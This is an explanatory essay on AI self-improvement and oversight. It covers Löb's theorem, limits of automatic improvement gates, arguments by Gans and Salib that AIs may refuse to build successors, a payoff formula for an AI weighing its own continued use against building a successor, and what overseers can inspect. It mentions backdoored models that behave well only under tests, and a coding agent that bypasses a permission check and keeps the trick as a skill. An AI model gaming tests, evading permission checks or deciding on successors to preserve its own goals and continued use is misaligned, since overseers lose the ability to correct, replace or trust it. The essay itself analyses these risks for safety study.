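The proof assumes that T proves □P → P. It uses a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P", a kind of self-referential sentence that Gödel showed how to construct.

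1. Suppose T proves S. Then T proves what S says, which is □S → P.
2. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves □S.
3. From these two results, T proves P.
4. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □S → □P. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □S → P.
5. But □S → P is what S says, so T has proved S. By steps 1 to 3, it also proves P.

Because an agent that rewrites its own code faces the same obstacle, the formal theory gives self-editing no advantage over building a successor.

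There are partial solutions. T can often prove that a weaker system is trustworthy, so the agent could build a successor that uses the weaker system, but each generation could then prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this steady loss. Each produces an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. The paper also suggests barring a machine from rewriting certain parts of its code, though this would prevent it from improving them.

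*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become contradictory once sentences can refer to themselves. The paper offers two logics that avoid this and still give a defensible account of a rational agent's knowledge and beliefs.

A neural network can still change itself without proving anything, as Qwen3.5-27B did when it edited its weights. The obstacle applies only to agents that insist on proof, and it limits how certain they can be. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model available for abstract reasoning about a successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable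 than a statistical estimate.

For neural networks, the greater difficulty is that nobody knows what theorem to prove. If a model's goals are a collection of habits, "the edited model has the same goals" has no formal definition, so even an AI that is brilliant at mathematics can't prove it.

### Testing in place of proof

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept all real improvements to an agent and nothing else. A gate is a program that examines the present agent and a proposed replacement, and must accept or reject the replacement. Suppose the present agent fails at some task, and the replacement is written to run the gate on itself, then fail at the task if the gate accepts it and succeed if the gate rejects it. Accepting the replacement lets in an agent that is no better, while rejecting it turns away an improvement.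 The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

A gate can work perfectly if it only has to apply a limited test to a finite list of proposals. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering the true score.

The agent in the proof is an extreme version of a realistic problem, more perverse than any ordinary edit would be. A model that can predict a test can behave well only during the test. Hubinger and colleagues' models, for example, wrote secure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2023. An AI that proposes its own edits shouldn't also control the test or know its exact contents.

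Test scores can mislead even when no agent is trying to exploit them. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that rewrite their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. If a score poorly predicts the abilities of an agent's descendants, it probably predicts their goals no better.

### An AI's reasons to refuse

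An AI that isn't sure a successor would share its goals might prefer not to build one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) makes this argument with an economic model in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. An AI that wants to make paperclips could switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. But the second AI is stronger, has different interests, and wants more resources than the first could protect. It would keep whatever it seized, so the paperclip AI leaves it switched off. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other, specialised AIs, so the model covers successors but not self-editing.

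The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, extends the argument to AIs that modify their own code. An AI can come into conflict with its successor even if it copies its goal exactly. Suppose an AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, and it builds a more capable AI with the same rule. Each gets credit only for its own paperclips, so the two compete for steel. An AI that modifies itself avoids creating a rival, but its improved version might still develop new subgoals that conflict with the original's goals.

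Readers of a forum version suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps and restore a backup if its goals shifted. Salib replied that a version with new goals would want to keep them. His objection applies only if the changed AI decides whether to restore the backup. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, a separate program made that decision.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that can improve itself would go ahead if it didn't see the danger, but would wait if it saw the danger and couldn't yet align the improved version. Salib considers waiting more likely, because recognising the danger takes less ability than doing cutting-edge AI research. Progress should therefore level off for a time around human level, at least if the decision is left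 to the AIs.

So far, AI systems have helped speed up research at Anthropic, and METR found no levelling off there. This isn't a fair test of Salib's prediction, because today's models do the work people give them and don't choose whether to have a successor.

A rational AI might also decide to take the risk. Let p be the chance that a successor shares its goals, G how many times more the successor would achieve, and q the chance that the AI stays in use if it refuses. If a successor with other goals is worth nothing to the AI, building one is the better bet when

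pG > q

With G = 10 and q = 1, the AI should build the successor if p is above 10%. AI companies replace their models regularly, so q may be far below 1. If q is 0.1, p only has to be above 1%. The calculation changes if waiting would raise p, for instance through progress in alignment research. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to delay than to refuse forever, unless the AI strongly dislikes risk or thinks a successor could actively harm its goals.

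People can't rely on this reluctance for protection. An AI with any goals would lose it as soon as it learned to align a successor with itself, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Developers could also train it away, probably without much effort, given how easily Hao and Ho changed their models' attitudes to successors. And if several AIs compete, each may build a successor because it expects the others to. Salib argues from results in algorithmic game theory that AIs could avoid such an arms race more easily than people can, but opaque networks might struggle to verify each other's promises.

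### What people could check

A self-edit can leave an exact record. Ling and colleagues logged every edit, so anyone can repeat them. One of their improved models differs from the original in only 16 numbers, and an overseer could undo the change by restoring those numbers, or compare the two versions by giving them the same questions. The model's explanation of an edit is much less useful, because the edit may work for a different reason.

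The record exists because a program outside the model makes the changes. An AI that altered itself while it was thinking might leave little for people to inspect. Edits could also come too fast for people to check. If an AI makes an edit every ten minutes and a thorough safety check takes a day, one team can check only one edit in 144.

When a company trains a successor, it can keep the data, code, test results and intermediate versions of the model. These records show how the company produced the weights, but they don't include a short, readable list of changes, so people have to rely mostly on tests and whatever interpretability research can find.

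Human oversight also requires tracing where a behaviour came from. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill and gets high scores for it. If developers train a later model on that agent's work, the model may inherit the trick. Deleting the stored skill would not then remove the trick from the new model's weights.

Training a successor takes months, which gives people time to stop. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. Pausing would be easier between two training runs than in the middle of thousands of self-edits.

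Requiring a person to approve each new model wouldn't guarantee much control. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares the approver to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that its successor is safe. Handing all alignment research to AIs doesn't solve this, because people would still have to get the creation of those AIs right, and that would be the last alignment work people did.

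An engineered successor could be the easiest to inspect, because its designer would know what each part is for. People might find the code that sets a goal, and for some parts they could check a proof. But even a clearly written program can be too long to review. If it had 100 million lines, a careful reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 250 working years.

The ideas in the program might also be too strange for human reviewers to understand. Conitzer imagines aliens who can predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but have too little intuition for the subject to ever conceive of the wheel. Human reviewers could be in the same position, able to say what every line does but not what the whole program makes possible. They could ask an AI to explain it, but then they would have to trust the explanation.

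Developers could limit this problem by rejecting any part that human engineers can't explain and test for themselves. This rule would probably make the successor less capable or slower to build, and a company that feared falling behind competitors would be tempted to drop it.
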